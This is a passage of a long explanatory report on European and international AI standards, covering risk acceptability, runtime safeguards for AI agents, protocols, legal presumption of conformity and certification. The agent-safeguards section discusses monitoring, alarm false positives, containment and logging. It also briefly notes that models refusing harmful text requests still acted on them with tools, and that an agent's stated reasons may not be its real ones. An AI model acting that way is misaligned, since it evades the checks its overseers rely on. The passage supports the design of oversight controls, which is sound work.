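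Annex C of the draft deals with these differences and has a section on setting acceptability criteria for interferences with rights. The annex is informative, but it could still have wide influence because the draft quality management standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), refers to prEN 18228 for the scope and strength of fundamental rights.

Under ISO 14971, a medical-device manufacturer can sometimes justify a risk that exceeds its criteria by showing that the device's medical benefits outweigh it. This is often reasonable, because a patient who accepts the risk of surgery for a new heart valve also benefits from the valve. The approach is poorly suited to risks to rights. With hiring software, for example, the employer gets most of the benefit while the rejected applicant bears the harm. ISO 14971 has a separate clause on weighing benefits against risks, but prEN 18228 has no clause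 with that title.

Prinzie raised this problem in *Managing the safety, health and fundamental right risks of AI systems*, on the forum of StandICT.eu, an EU-funded project that supports work on standards. Her example was software that decides who can enrol in an education programme. Wrongly rejecting a student might infringe the right to education, and she wrote that benefits elsewhere typically can't compensate for that. She said there were many ways to define acceptable risks to health and safety but a lack of methods for rights, and asked readers to suggest some. The only reply was sensible advice to combine technical, legal and ethical perspectives and involve the people affected, but it didn't include a method for setting the level.

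### Reasons to leave the level open

Like a performance threshold, an acceptable level of risk depends on what the system is for. One harm a year is far more serious if it is a patient's death than if it is a late exam result. The Carnegie Endowment describes the Act's requirements as deliberately open-ended because they apply to fields as different as medical devices and education. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on testing how well AI systems cope with errors and unfamiliar conditions, reports that the JRC wants a small number of requirements for all sectors, with special provisions for particular sectors only where strictly necessary. A committee following that approach could hardly list acceptable harms for every use.

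There is also a democratic argument against setting an acceptable level in a standard. If a standard limited how many people a year hiring software may reject because of illness, a private committee would be making one more public decision. *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, an opinion from the EESC, the EU's advisory committee of employers, workers and other groups, insists that standards should remain technical tools that support legislation and should not regulate workers' rights. On this view, JTC 21 was right to leave the number to legislators.

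Medical-device makers have long worked with ISO 14971, which sets no general level of acceptable risk, and this is also somewhat reassuring. But they get many of the missing limits from standards for particular products. IEC 60601-1, for instance, limits how much electric current may leak from a device into a patient. Hiring software has no comparable standard, and the JRC's preference for few sector-specific provisions makes one less likely.

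### Reasons to object

The democratic argument would be more convincing if legislators had set the levels themselves. Article 9 requires that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable" but leaves the level to be worked out later. The draft standard leaves it to the provider, which earns nothing from a product it judges too risky to sell. A firm that expects ten harms a year and has a limit of five can improve the software, but it can also find reasons to raise the limit to ten in the next version.

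The draft defines acceptable risk as a level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". Providers have no special knowledge of those values, so Fraser and Bello y Villarino argued that judging acceptability requires guidance or involvement from regulators and meaningful input from the people affected. The draft partly addresses this. It defines consultation, says that consulting helps ensure providers consider different views when they set their criteria, and lists groups that can represent affected people, such as charities and advocacy organisations. But consultation would be a weak check if providers could ignore the responses.

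Some critics reject the calculation itself. Lawyers usually ask whether someone has violated a right, and a yes or no answer doesn't fit easily into a grid of probability and severity. The person wrongly rejected because of cancer treatment has the same claim whether the software made one such mistake that year or ten. Mantelero (2025), a law professor, argues that a mainly risk-based approach is weak because it does not put key principles for AI at the centre of the regulation.

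This objection is right that the provider's criteria can't remove the individual's claim. It is less useful to an engineer, because no hiring process, with or without software, can be guaranteed never to discriminate. Someone has to decide when the product is ready, and a product expected to cause one harm is better than one expected to cause ten. Numerical criteria seem most defensible for accidental errors that the provider has tried to prevent. They are a poor way to justify an interference built into the product, such as recording guesses about everyone's health.

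Differences between sectors are a good reason not to set one acceptable level of risk for all of them, but they don't explain why providers should set their levels alone. As with fairness metrics, a standard could leave the choice to providers and still require them to publish it. It could also require them to state their criteria both as a rate and as an expected number of people affected, and to have someone outside the company review those criteria.

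### The public enquiry

Countries collected comments on the draft at different times. Finland's comment period ran from 10 May to 9 July 2026, according to *Ehdotuksen tiedot* (2026), the draft's page on the site of the Finnish standards body SFS. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists a German comment period from 11 September to 11 November and a price of at least €173.40 for a copy of the draft. No overall result appears to have become public by early December 2026.

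A draft standard that fails its enquiry can still be completed, as the quality management standard was. ETUC reported in February 2026 that the draft had received 1,288 comments and had failed on both the number of countries in favour and their share of the population. JTC 21 worked through the objections, and the EU later cited the finished standard.

iTeh Standards lists 30 March 2027 as the planned publication date for prEN 18228, which would miss the late-2026 target. The accelerated procedure can leave comments for the next edition, so a national body that wants the first edition to set limits, or to require publication of the criteria, may have a better chance if the draft fails.

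## Safeguards that act while the system is running

Under prEN 18228, a provider does most of its risk management before release. This suits hiring software that reads a CV and returns a ranking, but it suits AI agents less well because an agent chooses its next step while it works, and nobody can list all the possible steps in advance.

Suppose a company lets an agent order its office supplies. One morning the agent finds no printer toner in the stockroom records and orders €400 worth. The delivery is late, so the agent orders another €400 worth each morning, and after 20 working days it has spent €8,000. The harm came from repeating orders that a tester would have passed individually, because each met an apparent need, went to a reputable vendor and had a fair price.

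Small error rates also compound over long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99.5% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it has about a 78% chance (0.995⁵⁰) of completing 50 steps without a mistake, even though a product test that scored single steps would show 99.5% accuracy.

A company can satisfy a governance framework for organisations, such as ISO/IEC 42001, while the agent it runs has no meaningful controls on its actions (Koch 2026, *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*). Testing what a model writes doesn't fill this gap. *Beyond Task Success*, which Koch co-wrote, cites research in which models that refused harmful requests in text did not reliably refuse them when they had tools to act with.

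### Turning an objective into a control

Koch proposes a method for deciding where each safeguard belongs. An engineer starts with an objective from a standard or a company policy, such as "ensure access is authorized and auditable", and rewrites it as a control with seven parts:

κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩

Koch gives the example of an agent that buys things for a company under a rule that it may order only from approved vendors. The second column below shows Koch's spending limit in the same form, with an invented owner.

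| Part of the control | Approved vendors | Spending limit |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts (a) | The purchasing agent | The purchasing agent |
| Action (x) | Create a purchase order | Create a purchase order |
| What it affects (r) | A vendor record | The company's money |
| Condition (φ) | The vendor is on the approved list | The order is above €5,000 |
| Decision (δ) | Allow if true, deny if false | Hold the order until a person approves it |
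| Evidence (ε) | A signed record of the lookup, the decision and the order | The approval, the requester's identity and the time, in a log that nobody can alter |
| Owner (o) | The purchasing department | The finance director |

This form makes it hard to leave a requirement vague. An engineer who tried to enter "Purchases should be subject to appropriate oversight" in the table would notice that it has no condition, decision or owner.

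The engineer then judges whether software can enforce the control at the moment of action. Koch's criteria include whether the harm must be prevented in advance, whether software has access to the facts it needs, how precise the rule is, how much social or ethical judgement the rule requires, and how easily someone could undo a mistake. The records must also show clearly what happened. The answers determine whether the control goes into the design, the running system or a later audit, and many controls need more than one. Unclear cases with serious consequences go to a person.

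Koch applies this to five requirements:

| Requirement | Can software enforce it during operation? | Where the controls go |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved vendors receive orders. | High | Design: limit which vendor directory the agent uses. Operation: check the vendor before creating an order. |
| Purchases above €5,000 need human approval. | High | Operation: hold the order. |
| The agent can use only the systems it needs. | High to medium | Design: issue narrow credentials. Operation: authorise particular tools and actions. |
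| Supplier ranking is fair, explainable and contestable. | Low | Design of the ranking, regular audits, and human review of exceptions. |
| Every action that changes something is traceable and replayable. | Medium to high | Operation: record it. Later: store and replay the records. |

The vendor check is easy because the software has the vendor's identity before it sends the order, and the vendor is either on the list or not. Limiting the agent to purchasing tools makes this easier still, because it leaves fewer ways of spending money to check. The €5,000 limit is just as precise, but the company has to choose the figure because neither ISO nor NIST supplies one.

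Software alone cannot enforce the requirement to be "fair and contestable". It could perfectly enforce a rule that no supplier gets more than 30% of the orders, but that rule wouldn't help a new supplier that the agent always ranks last. Koch warns against narrowing a broad requirement into a misleading rule in this way. Software can still help, for instance by refusing to complete a ranking that has no explanation attached, but someone has to judge whether the explanation is good and whether a supplier's complaint is justified.

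None of the five requirements would have stopped the toner orders, although the records would have made them easy to find afterwards. Stopping them requires a rule that takes earlier actions into account, such as "hold any order for an item that is already on its way". *Beyond Task Success* describes research that makes such rules possible by checking each proposed action against the agent's identity, its steps so far and the state of the organisation. The toner rule is as precise as the vendor list, but someone has to think of it before the repeat orders are placed.

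Koch worked from public summaries of the ISO standards and did not test the method empirically, leaving trials on real agents to future work. *Beyond Task Success* sorts requirements with four similar questions, but it also presents no new experimental data and is hardly independent support. So there is no evidence yet that companies using the method prevent more harm, or that two engineers would put the same requirement in the same place. The method seems most useful in a design review, where it can stop a team from claiming that a software rule is enough to ensure fairness.

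### Limiting what an agent can reach

Many people give agents their own passwords because it is the quickest way to get started. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agents and identity, explains why this is a bad idea. If the purchasing agent logs in as Alice to buy toner, the purchase is recorded as hers, and nobody can tell her actions from the agent's. The agent can also do everything she can. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it.

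Those permissions should also be narrow and short-lived. Some access keys work for years and give anyone who holds them access to an entire service. A better credential for the purchasing agent might expire after ten minutes and only let the agent create orders with approved vendors. The possible damage would then be much smaller if the credential leaked or the agent went wrong.

Agents can also pass work to other agents. If the second agent only compares prices, it needs to read quotes but not place orders, so it should have narrower permissions than the first. NIST says existing standards can provide short-lived, tightly limited credentials, but specifications for carrying permissions along a chain of people and agents are still in development.

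Deciding how narrow the permissions should be is harder. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, ask how a company can grant an agent the least access it needs when it can't fully predict what the agent will have to do. They also ask what should happen when an agent combines information from several places. For example, an employee might be allowed to see how many people work in each team and what each team costs. If one team has a single member, an agent that combines the two figures reveals that person's salary.

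Access limits also can't determine what an agent does with the access it has. The toner agent needed permission to order toner.

### Approvals, alarms and stop buttons

A person can supervise an agent by approving actions before they happen (often called "human in the loop") or by watching and stepping in when something goes wrong ("human on the loop"). The OCC (2026), a US bank supervisor, covers both in its framework for examining how banks use AI.

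Approval works badly if people have to give it too often. Suppose the purchasing agent places 2,000 orders a month, of which 100 are above €5,000 and 1,200 are above €500. At three minutes per order, a manager would spend 5 hours a month on approvals with a €5,000 threshold and 60 hours with a €500 threshold. A manager with 1,200 requests a month will probably start clicking "approve" without reading them. NIST calls this consent fatigue and warns that it undermines the accountability approval is meant to provide. It also suggests that standards may not yet cover the problem. Some AI companies are trying to reduce the number of requests by letting people approve a plan for the whole task at the start.

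Automated alarms can have the same problem. A vendor list gives a definite answer, but some controls use a model to estimate whether an action looks harmful. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions a month, of which 10 are harmful, and the alarm catches 95% of harmful actions while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones:

Harmful actions flagged = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

Harmless actions flagged = 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

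Fewer than one alarm in 100 is then real, so reviewers will soon learn to expect false ones. Koch cites one such control, ToolSafe, which reduced harmful uses of tools by 65% on average when the agents were under attack, and also helped them complete about 10% more of their harmless tasks. About a third of the harmful actions still remained. Koch therefore wants companies to measure how many harmful actions a control catches, how many harmless ones it blocks, and how much delay and extra review it causes.

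A stop button has a different limit because it can't undo what the agent has already done. If the agent has already sent an order, stopping the agent doesn't cancel the contract. This is a good reason to put checks before actions that are hard to undo, and to decide in advance what the agent should leave behind if someone stops it halfway through a task. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), written for developers and evaluators of highly capable agents, recommends ways to block or end an agent's activity quickly. It also advises verifying that containment works before the agent resumes.

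Logs are needed to find out which step went wrong, though they don't prevent the error at the time. Koch's full record for the purchasing agent includes who acted, the tools used, their inputs and results, and the rules that applied. Booth and colleagues ask how agents can also record their intent in a form that nobody can tamper with. Intent is harder to record than actions because an agent's stated reason, like the talking toy's, may not be the real one.

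### What the European standards ask for

EN 304 223, ETSI's baseline security standard for AI, grew out of a voluntary code of practice from the British government. Several of its thirteen principles concern systems in operation, including those on enabling human responsibility and monitoring how a system behaves. Operators have to log what the system and its users do so they can investigate incidents. An AI system that connects to other systems should have only the permissions there that its function requires.

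This covers the purchasing agent's narrow credentials and its log. But the standard is about security, so an agent could meet it and still rank suppliers unfairly. The standard also applies to AI systems in general, so it can't specify which permissions a purchasing agent needs or how much the agent may spend without approval.

The draft prEN 18229-1, from JTC 21, covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and is meant to support three articles of the AI Act. Under those articles, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Employers and other deployers must get enough information to interpret its output. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust automated output too much, disregard or override its output, and stop it.

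The draft therefore matters for hiring software. An agent that buys toner would normally fall outside the Act's high-risk categories regardless of how much money it could spend, so its owner would not have to follow these articles.

Checking that hiring software has an override button is much easier than checking that recruiters will use it when they should. A standard could require, for example, that when 50 known errors are placed among 1,000 rankings, recruiters working at normal speed correct at least 45. This would test the software and its users together, and it would expose a design that hides the reasons for a ranking three screens away. However, the result would also depend on how tired and how well trained the recruiters were, which the provider does not control.

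In July 2026, providers had a finished European standard for security, but JTC 21 was still developing the detailed requirements on human oversight.

### NIST's work on agents in 2026

In the United States, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, its three parts are support for industry-led standards, support for open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) adds that NIST will look for gaps in existing standards and write voluntary guidelines to inform the industry's work.

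The most developed part concerns identity and authorisation. The paper by Booth and colleagues, published that February, proposed using products already on the market to show in a laboratory how companies could apply existing identity standards to agents. The demonstration would link each agent to the person it acts for, limit its access, log its actions and track where its instructions and data came from. The result would be a practical guide with worked examples.

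The first version of the project would cover only agents inside a company, where the company has more control, and not agents from untrusted outside sources. For example, it would not help an employer whose hiring system had to deal with thousands of applicants' own agents.

The paper attracted more than 600 formal responses. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the description of a conference talk for 10 November, still called the demonstration project "planned". NIST had meanwhile published a good deal of related guidance:

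- NIST (2026) finalised guidelines in September on protecting the digital tokens that give people and software access to online services.
- Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, continued the series of posts on agent identity in October.
- NIST has proposed sets of security controls for single agents and for groups of agents.
- NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published in November, lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for further work. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that NIST's recent documents use for AI.

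This is fast for standards work, and the August post already gives engineers sound advice. But none of these documents is a finished agent standard that a maker could claim to follow. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that NIST's frameworks still often influence regulators and buyers.

### How shared protocols spread a safeguard

Shared protocols can spread a safeguard in a way that other standards can't, because requests that don't comply with the protocol fail. For example, a protocol can require every request to carry proof of who is asking and on whose authority. By contrast, a company can buy a standard on good management and ignore half of it without anything visibly breaking.

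If 50 AI agents from different makers need to work with 200 business tools, there are 10,000 possible connections, and each could have its own way of checking permissions. If all 250 products instead implement one shared protocol, a safeguard in that protocol would protect every connection, including those of small firms that couldn't have designed the safeguard themselves.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, lets agents find and use outside tools and data in a consistent way. Booth and colleagues explain that it mainly uses OAuth, an established standard for granting limited access, to authorise agents. MCP's designers could therefore build on years of work on access control instead of inventing their own system.

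A protocol reliably spreads only the safeguards it requires. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), for example, lets an agent ask its user for more information during a task. NIST considers this very useful for keeping an agent on course, but notes that an agent could also use it to request passwords or other sensitive data. The protocol includes a warning against this, but warnings rank last in the order of controls used in risk management.

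Protocols can also carry information about a system. In *Position*, Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) propose a standard machine-readable file that would accompany each AI system and describe its bias, energy use and data sources. It would include at least one overall measure of fairness and one broken down by group. An employer's purchasing software could then automatically reject a hiring tool whose file lacked error rates for different groups. Checks during operation would still be needed because, as Wasi and colleagues acknowledge, a model can behave differently on untested inputs.

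Products that share a protocol also share its weaknesses. If one maker writes a faulty permission check, the problem is limited to its own customers, but a fault in the protocol may affect all 250 products at once, and fixing it requires 250 makers to update. During the change, each maker must either reject products that haven't updated, which breaks its customers' connections, or accept them, which leaves the weakness in place. A protocol therefore needs a way to retire old versions and someone with the authority to do it.

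That authority is valuable to whoever holds it. Wasi and colleagues warn that established companies can capture technical standards, tie them to their own products or make compliance too expensive for smaller rivals. They want open standards that anyone can extend, with free working examples and public support for small firms. Without such measures, a company that controlled a dominant agent protocol could shut out competitors with a change it described as a security update, and outsiders might find it hard to tell whether that description was accurate.

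## How a voluntary standard gains legal force

A request that breaks a shared protocol fails at once, but a provider that ignores a standard on risk or fairness faces no such immediate failure. A law can give providers a reason to follow these standards, either by requiring it or by keeping the standards voluntary and making legal compliance easier for firms that follow them. The EU's AI Act takes the second approach.

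### From a legal duty to a cited standard

The EU AI Act sets out what a high-risk system must achieve but mostly not how. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure or test. EU product law has worked this way since the 1980s. Legislators set the essential requirements for products such as toys or lifts, and standards bodies work out the technical detail.

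According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, the formal request that starts the work covers ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. JTC 21 then drafts the standards. Each standard has legal effect only for the articles of the Act that its Annex Z matches to its clauses. If the annex to a logging standard doesn't match any clause to the article on human oversight, following the whole standard does not show that a provider meets that article.

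Finally, the Commission compares the finished text with the Act. If it is satisfied, it adopts a decision that cites the standard in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity starts with that citation. CEN and CENELEC adopted the first AI Act standard, EN 18286 on quality management, on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. During the three months in between, a provider could buy the standard and follow all of it but would gain no legal advantage by doing so.

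### What the presumption changes

Suppose a national authority has doubts about the hiring software. If the provider designed its own quality management system, it has to explain why that system meets the Act's requirements, and the authority may not be convinced. If the provider followed the cited standard instead, the authority must initially assume that the provider complied. The European Commission describes this as shifting the burden of proof to public authorities, which must then disprove conformity.

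An authority can still disprove the presumption that a provider complies by showing that the provider didn't follow the standard, that the standard doesn't cover the duty in question, or that the standard itself has a gap. The Commission's reply to the European Ombudsman described manufacturers who rely on cited standards as "automatically deemed compliant", which overstates the effect of a presumption that authorities can disprove.

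The provider remains responsible for complying with the Act. It may prove compliance without using the standard, and if it does follow the standard, it must still correct a system that breaks the Act. The presumption also does not apply to other laws. A court could find for a rejected job applicant who sues an employer under discrimination law, even if the software's maker had followed every clause of the standard.

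### When a provider can check itself

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider has to complete a conformity assessment. Hiring software is high-risk but doesn't need an outside inspection. The provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation, then signs a declaration. Where the Act requires an outside check, a notified body, which is an organisation authorised by a member state for the purpose, carries it out.

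| System | Who checks it | What following the standards changes |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring software and most other uses on the Act's list | The provider | The provider can prove compliance more easily. |
| Biometric systems on the list, such as some face recognition | A notified body, unless the provider qualifies to check itself | A provider that has fully applied the relevant standards may check itself. |
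| AI safety components in regulated products, such as lifts | Whoever the law on that product requires | Where that law lets makers who follow standards avoid an outside check, they must follow AI standards too. |

The rule for regulated products comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act. Its condition is demanding, because the AI standards a maker follows must cover all the requirements for the system itself, including accuracy, data and human oversight. EN 18286 covers the provider's organisation instead, so in early December 2026 no maker could have met the condition with cited standards. This does little harm until the duties apply, but if the other standards arrive late, more makers will need a notified body, and there may not be enough of them. The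 Omnibus partly addresses this by letting bodies that already inspect such products assess their AI as well, provided they apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

### The AI Act's missed deadlines

The Commission's request of May 2023 gave CEN and CENELEC a deadline of April 2025, which they missed. An updated request in June 2025 moved the deadline to August, and they missed that too. The dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026.

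Providers of hiring software were meanwhile due to take on their main duties on 2 August 2026, with no cited standard to follow. The EU postponed these duties through the Omnibus. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* confirms that the Omnibus, dated 8 July 2026, entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. Duties for hiring and the other listed uses now begin on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for AI in regulated products begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

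In its recitals, the passages that explain a law's purpose, the European Union blames the delay on late standards and on the slow creation of national authorities and conformity assessment arrangements. Governments therefore share responsibility with the standards committees.

The extra time also has a lasting effect on which systems the Act covers. A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the duties begin can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A firm could sell its hiring software to one employer in November 2027 and then sell the same design to hundreds more. Software that changes often will probably lose this exemption fairly soon, but a product that nobody improves could keep it for years, so the exemption rewards providers for leaving their products unimproved.

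The remaining standards may not arrive in time even for the new dates. If prEN 18228, on risk management, appears as planned on 30 March 2027 and the Commission again takes three months to cite it, providers will have the presumption from about the start of July and five months to adapt before the duties begin.

### What EN 18286 asks of a provider

Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, meaning written policies, procedures and instructions for meeting their duties. It lists 13 aspects that the quality management system must cover. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reproduces the table of contents and opening pages of the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, whose topics closely follow that list. The examples in the last column are invented.

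| Article 17 | Topic in the draft standard | What the hiring software's provider might show |
|---|---|---|
| A strategy for complying with the Act, including how to handle changes | Strategy for regulatory compliance; changes to AI systems | A rule for deciding when a new language model requires a fresh assessment |
| Procedures for design, testing and validation | Design and development; verification and validation | A record that the tests took place before release, and who acted on the results |
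| Data management | Data management | Where the CVs in the training data came from |
| Risk management | Actions to address risks | A current list of hazards, with an owner for each |
| Monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents | Post-market monitoring; reporting serious incidents | A channel through which employers report wrongful rejections |
| Resources, including security of supply | Resources; supply chain | A contract that makes the model's supplier announce updates |
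| An accountability framework | Roles, responsibility and authorities | The name of the manager who can stop a release |

The draft's introduction suggests treating quality as compliance with all the Act's duties for providers. In ordinary quality management, quality has more to do with satisfying customers. The difference matters for hiring software because the customer is the employer, who might be satisfied with a tool that treats applicants badly.

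The draft goes beyond the list in Article 17. It has a clause on environmental sustainability and an annex on consulting interested parties, including people the system affects, about fundamental rights. The annex is only informative, so providers don't have to follow it.

The draft also contains no normative references, which are other standards that a user must also apply. A provider therefore needs a process for managing risk but can choose the method. This made it possible to finish EN 18286 before the standards on risk, data and accuracy, but it also limits what the standard can guarantee. For example, the provider in the table could keep excellent records of a test that used the wrong fairness metric.

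The Omnibus lets all small and medium-sized businesses meet the quality management duty in a simplified way, an option previously limited to the very smallest. It also requires the quality management system to be proportionate to the provider's size, without lowering the level of protection. A medical-device maker with an existing quality system can add the AI requirements to it instead of running a second one.

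Despite the citation, it is not entirely clear how far the presumption covers quality management. The European Commission's amended request describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, which contain the requirements for the system itself, but quality management is in Article 17. The Omnibus added a passage about future standards that mentions a presumption for both groups of duties, and the Commission has cited EN 18286 under the Act, so it evidently expects the presumption to cover quality management. A provider that relied entirely on the presumption for its defence might still have to argue in court that it does.

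Nine of the ten requested areas still had no cited standard when the European Parliament updated its timeline. They include most of what determines how the software treats an applicant, such as the quality of its data, its accuracy and the recruiter's ability to overrule it. Under the Omnibus, the Commission must also request further standards to help makers of regulated products comply with both the AI Act and the law on their product.

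### A code of practice for general-purpose models

The hiring software may run on a general-purpose AI model, which can do many tasks and which other firms build into their products. The makers of such models have separate duties, which have applied since August 2025. The Act also allows for harmonised standards for these duties, with the same presumption, but the Commission had not requested any by October 2026. The Commission points model makers to a code of practice instead.

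Independent experts drafted the code in less than a year, with comments from companies, academics and civil society, and published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. The Commission has assessed the code as adequate, so signatories can rely on it to show that they meet their duties. But the Omnibus notes that codes have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

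The difference may be modest in practice. The Commission enforces the duties on model makers and has already judged the code adequate, so it would be awkward for it to fault a company that had done everything in the code. But the Commission does not have to presume that the company complied, and the company still has to show that it did. A model maker's signature also does not help the hiring software's provider meet its own duties under the Act.

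The main argument for a code is speed. A standard that took three and a half years would describe models several generations old. The code's drafters saved some of that time by keeping the wording fairly general. For example, Commitment 8, on who is responsible for managing the most serious risks, requires model makers to assign four kinds of responsibility (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance), to give those people enough money, staff, information and computing power, and to promote a "healthy risk culture". In October 2026, 15 months after the code appeared, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret this one commitment. It analyses the text much as a lawyer would analyse a statute, borrows from practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with priorities and a detailed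 checklist. A standards committee would have had to debate much of this before publishing.

### American state laws

In Texas, following a recognised framework can form part of a legal defence. The state's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans certain intentional uses of AI, including developing a system in order to discriminate unlawfully. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's risk management profile for generative AI or another nationally or internationally recognised framework.

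Nobody in Texas compares the framework with the law beforehand, as the Commission does for the EU presumption. NIST also wrote its framework as voluntary guidance rather than as a set of "shall" clauses, so it is hard to say what substantial compliance would look like. A court would have to work that out after something had gone wrong. But the Texan approach does give companies a reason to look for their own violations, which the EU presumption doesn't directly do.

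Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI required organisations that use AI in decisions such as hiring to run a risk management programme, and named NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as benchmarks for it. A company that met the law's requirements would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care. Legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one that focuses on notices and explanations and starts in 2027. The risk management requirement therefore never took effect.

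California's SB 53, also in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful models. The largest of them must publish a safety framework that describes how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practice. The law doesn't require a particular standard or offer any advantage for following one. But these developers must keep to the framework they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer could therefore make a voluntary standard binding on itself by promising to use it in its framework, though it could avoid that risk by promising very little.

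### China's compulsory labelling standard

In China, standards with the prefix "GB" are mandatory and those with "GB/T" are recommended. Chinese law forbids companies to sell products or provide services that fail a mandatory standard. GB 45438-2025, on labelling AI-generated content, took effect in September 2025 together with government rules on the same subject.

The standard requires a visible label on an image to contain text at least 5% as high as the image's shorter side. Files must also carry hidden information, in a set format, that identifies the content as AI-generated and names the service that produced it. Online platforms must check for this information and warn users when they find it.

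A provider in China does not need a presumption of conformity, because it is legally required to follow the standard, and an inspector can check a label by measuring it. However, a firm with a better way to mark content must use the official one as well. Compulsory standards also suit labels far better than they suit fairness. A compulsory standard for hiring software would have to name a fairness metric and a permitted gap, a choice European drafters have been reluctant to make.

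### Should the law have waited?

The objection to the European delay is that applicants lost 16 months of protection because private committees failed to finish their documents, even though Parliament and the Council had passed the law. Those committees already face criticism over their membership, and it is uncomfortable that their delays could also affect when a law applies.

Nobody can consistently check whether companies meet a duty without an agreed method for measuring compliance. If one national authority compared false negative rates and another compared positive predictive values, the same hiring software could pass in Ireland and fail in Spain. Large companies could pay lawyers to manage that uncertainty, but small ones might leave the market.

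This is a good argument for delaying the duties on accuracy, robustness and bias. But the Omnibus postponed nearly all the high-risk duties together, including several that need no new method of measurement. An employer doesn't need a European standard to tell applicants that software is helping to decide about them, and a provider can write clear instructions or keep a log without one. Those duties could have started in August 2026, even if the first logs had differed from firm to firm.

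The EU has also acted without standards elsewhere. Since 2 December 2026, the Omnibus has banned AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems built for other purposes if they can foreseeably produce such images and lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. No harmonised standard defines those words. The EU explains only that safeguards should match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. Authorities must therefore judge each case, and legislators evidently preferred some inconsistency to waiting for a standard.

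The Commission could also write the missing methods itself, as common specifications, which carry the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard. *Common Specifications*, a brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade, doubts that this would be simple. It asks who would take part and whether the process would be as open as standardisation, and notes that world trade rules require technical regulations to build on international standards. The Commission would also need many of the same scarce experts.

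The Commission's proposal for the Omnibus tied the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other support, with the present dates as a final limit. Parliament and the Council fixed the dates instead, which limits the committees' influence. The duties on hiring software will begin on 2 December 2027 whether or not JTC 21 has finished, unless legislators move the date again.

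## Certification, purchasing and the evidence on practice

Before the AI Act's main duties begin in December 2027, employers can ask for safeguards in hiring software by buying it only from certified providers. The best-known certificate for AI shows that an outside body has checked an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems.

Such a demand can pass down a chain of suppliers. If a large employer insists on a certificate, its software provider has a reason to get one, and may then ask the same of the company whose AI model it uses. An insurer could also offer better terms to a certified provider, and a city council could give it extra points in a tender. Similarly, *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) reports that Ford required its suppliers to get certified to ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management.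 CEN-CENELEC's *IFAN publishes full report of International Standards Users Survey 2025* summarises a survey answered by 861 users of standards. Quality and safety were their main reasons for adopting standards, but supplier requirements also helped justify everyday use.

Potoski and Prakash compare certification to joining a club. Members pay for the safeguards and the audits, and in return they get a good reputation that non-members can't share. As more firms join, membership does less to make any of them stand out. But by then a firm without a certificate may be losing contracts, so the pressure to join can continue.

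### The management cycle and its controls

ISO/IEC 42001 has the same structure as ISO 9001, the quality standard, and ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard. Its requirements, in clauses 4 to 10, follow the Plan-Do-Check-Act cycle, from understanding the organisation's situation to improving the management system.

The provider of the hiring software might identify the risk that it rejects people because of gaps in employment, and set a goal of halving such rejections within a year (plan). Engineers then change the ranking (do). An internal auditor examines whether they followed the plan, and managers review the results (check). If the change has helped parents but not people who were ill, the managers order another change (act), and the cycle starts again. The provider sets the goal, so a much less ambitious one could also fit the cycle.

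Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls under nine objectives, as *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* explains. The controls cover areas such as policy, roles, data and supplier relationships. An organisation doesn't have to apply all of them. It works out which controls its risks call for, compares them with the annex, and writes a "statement of applicability" that justifies each control it includes or leaves out.

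A provider might leave out a control that would let outsiders report harm, because it expects employers to handle complaints. An auditor can challenge that reason, and so can an employer that asks to see the statement that records it. Rejected applicants will probably never see the statement, because the provider doesn't have to publish it.

### Who checks the auditor

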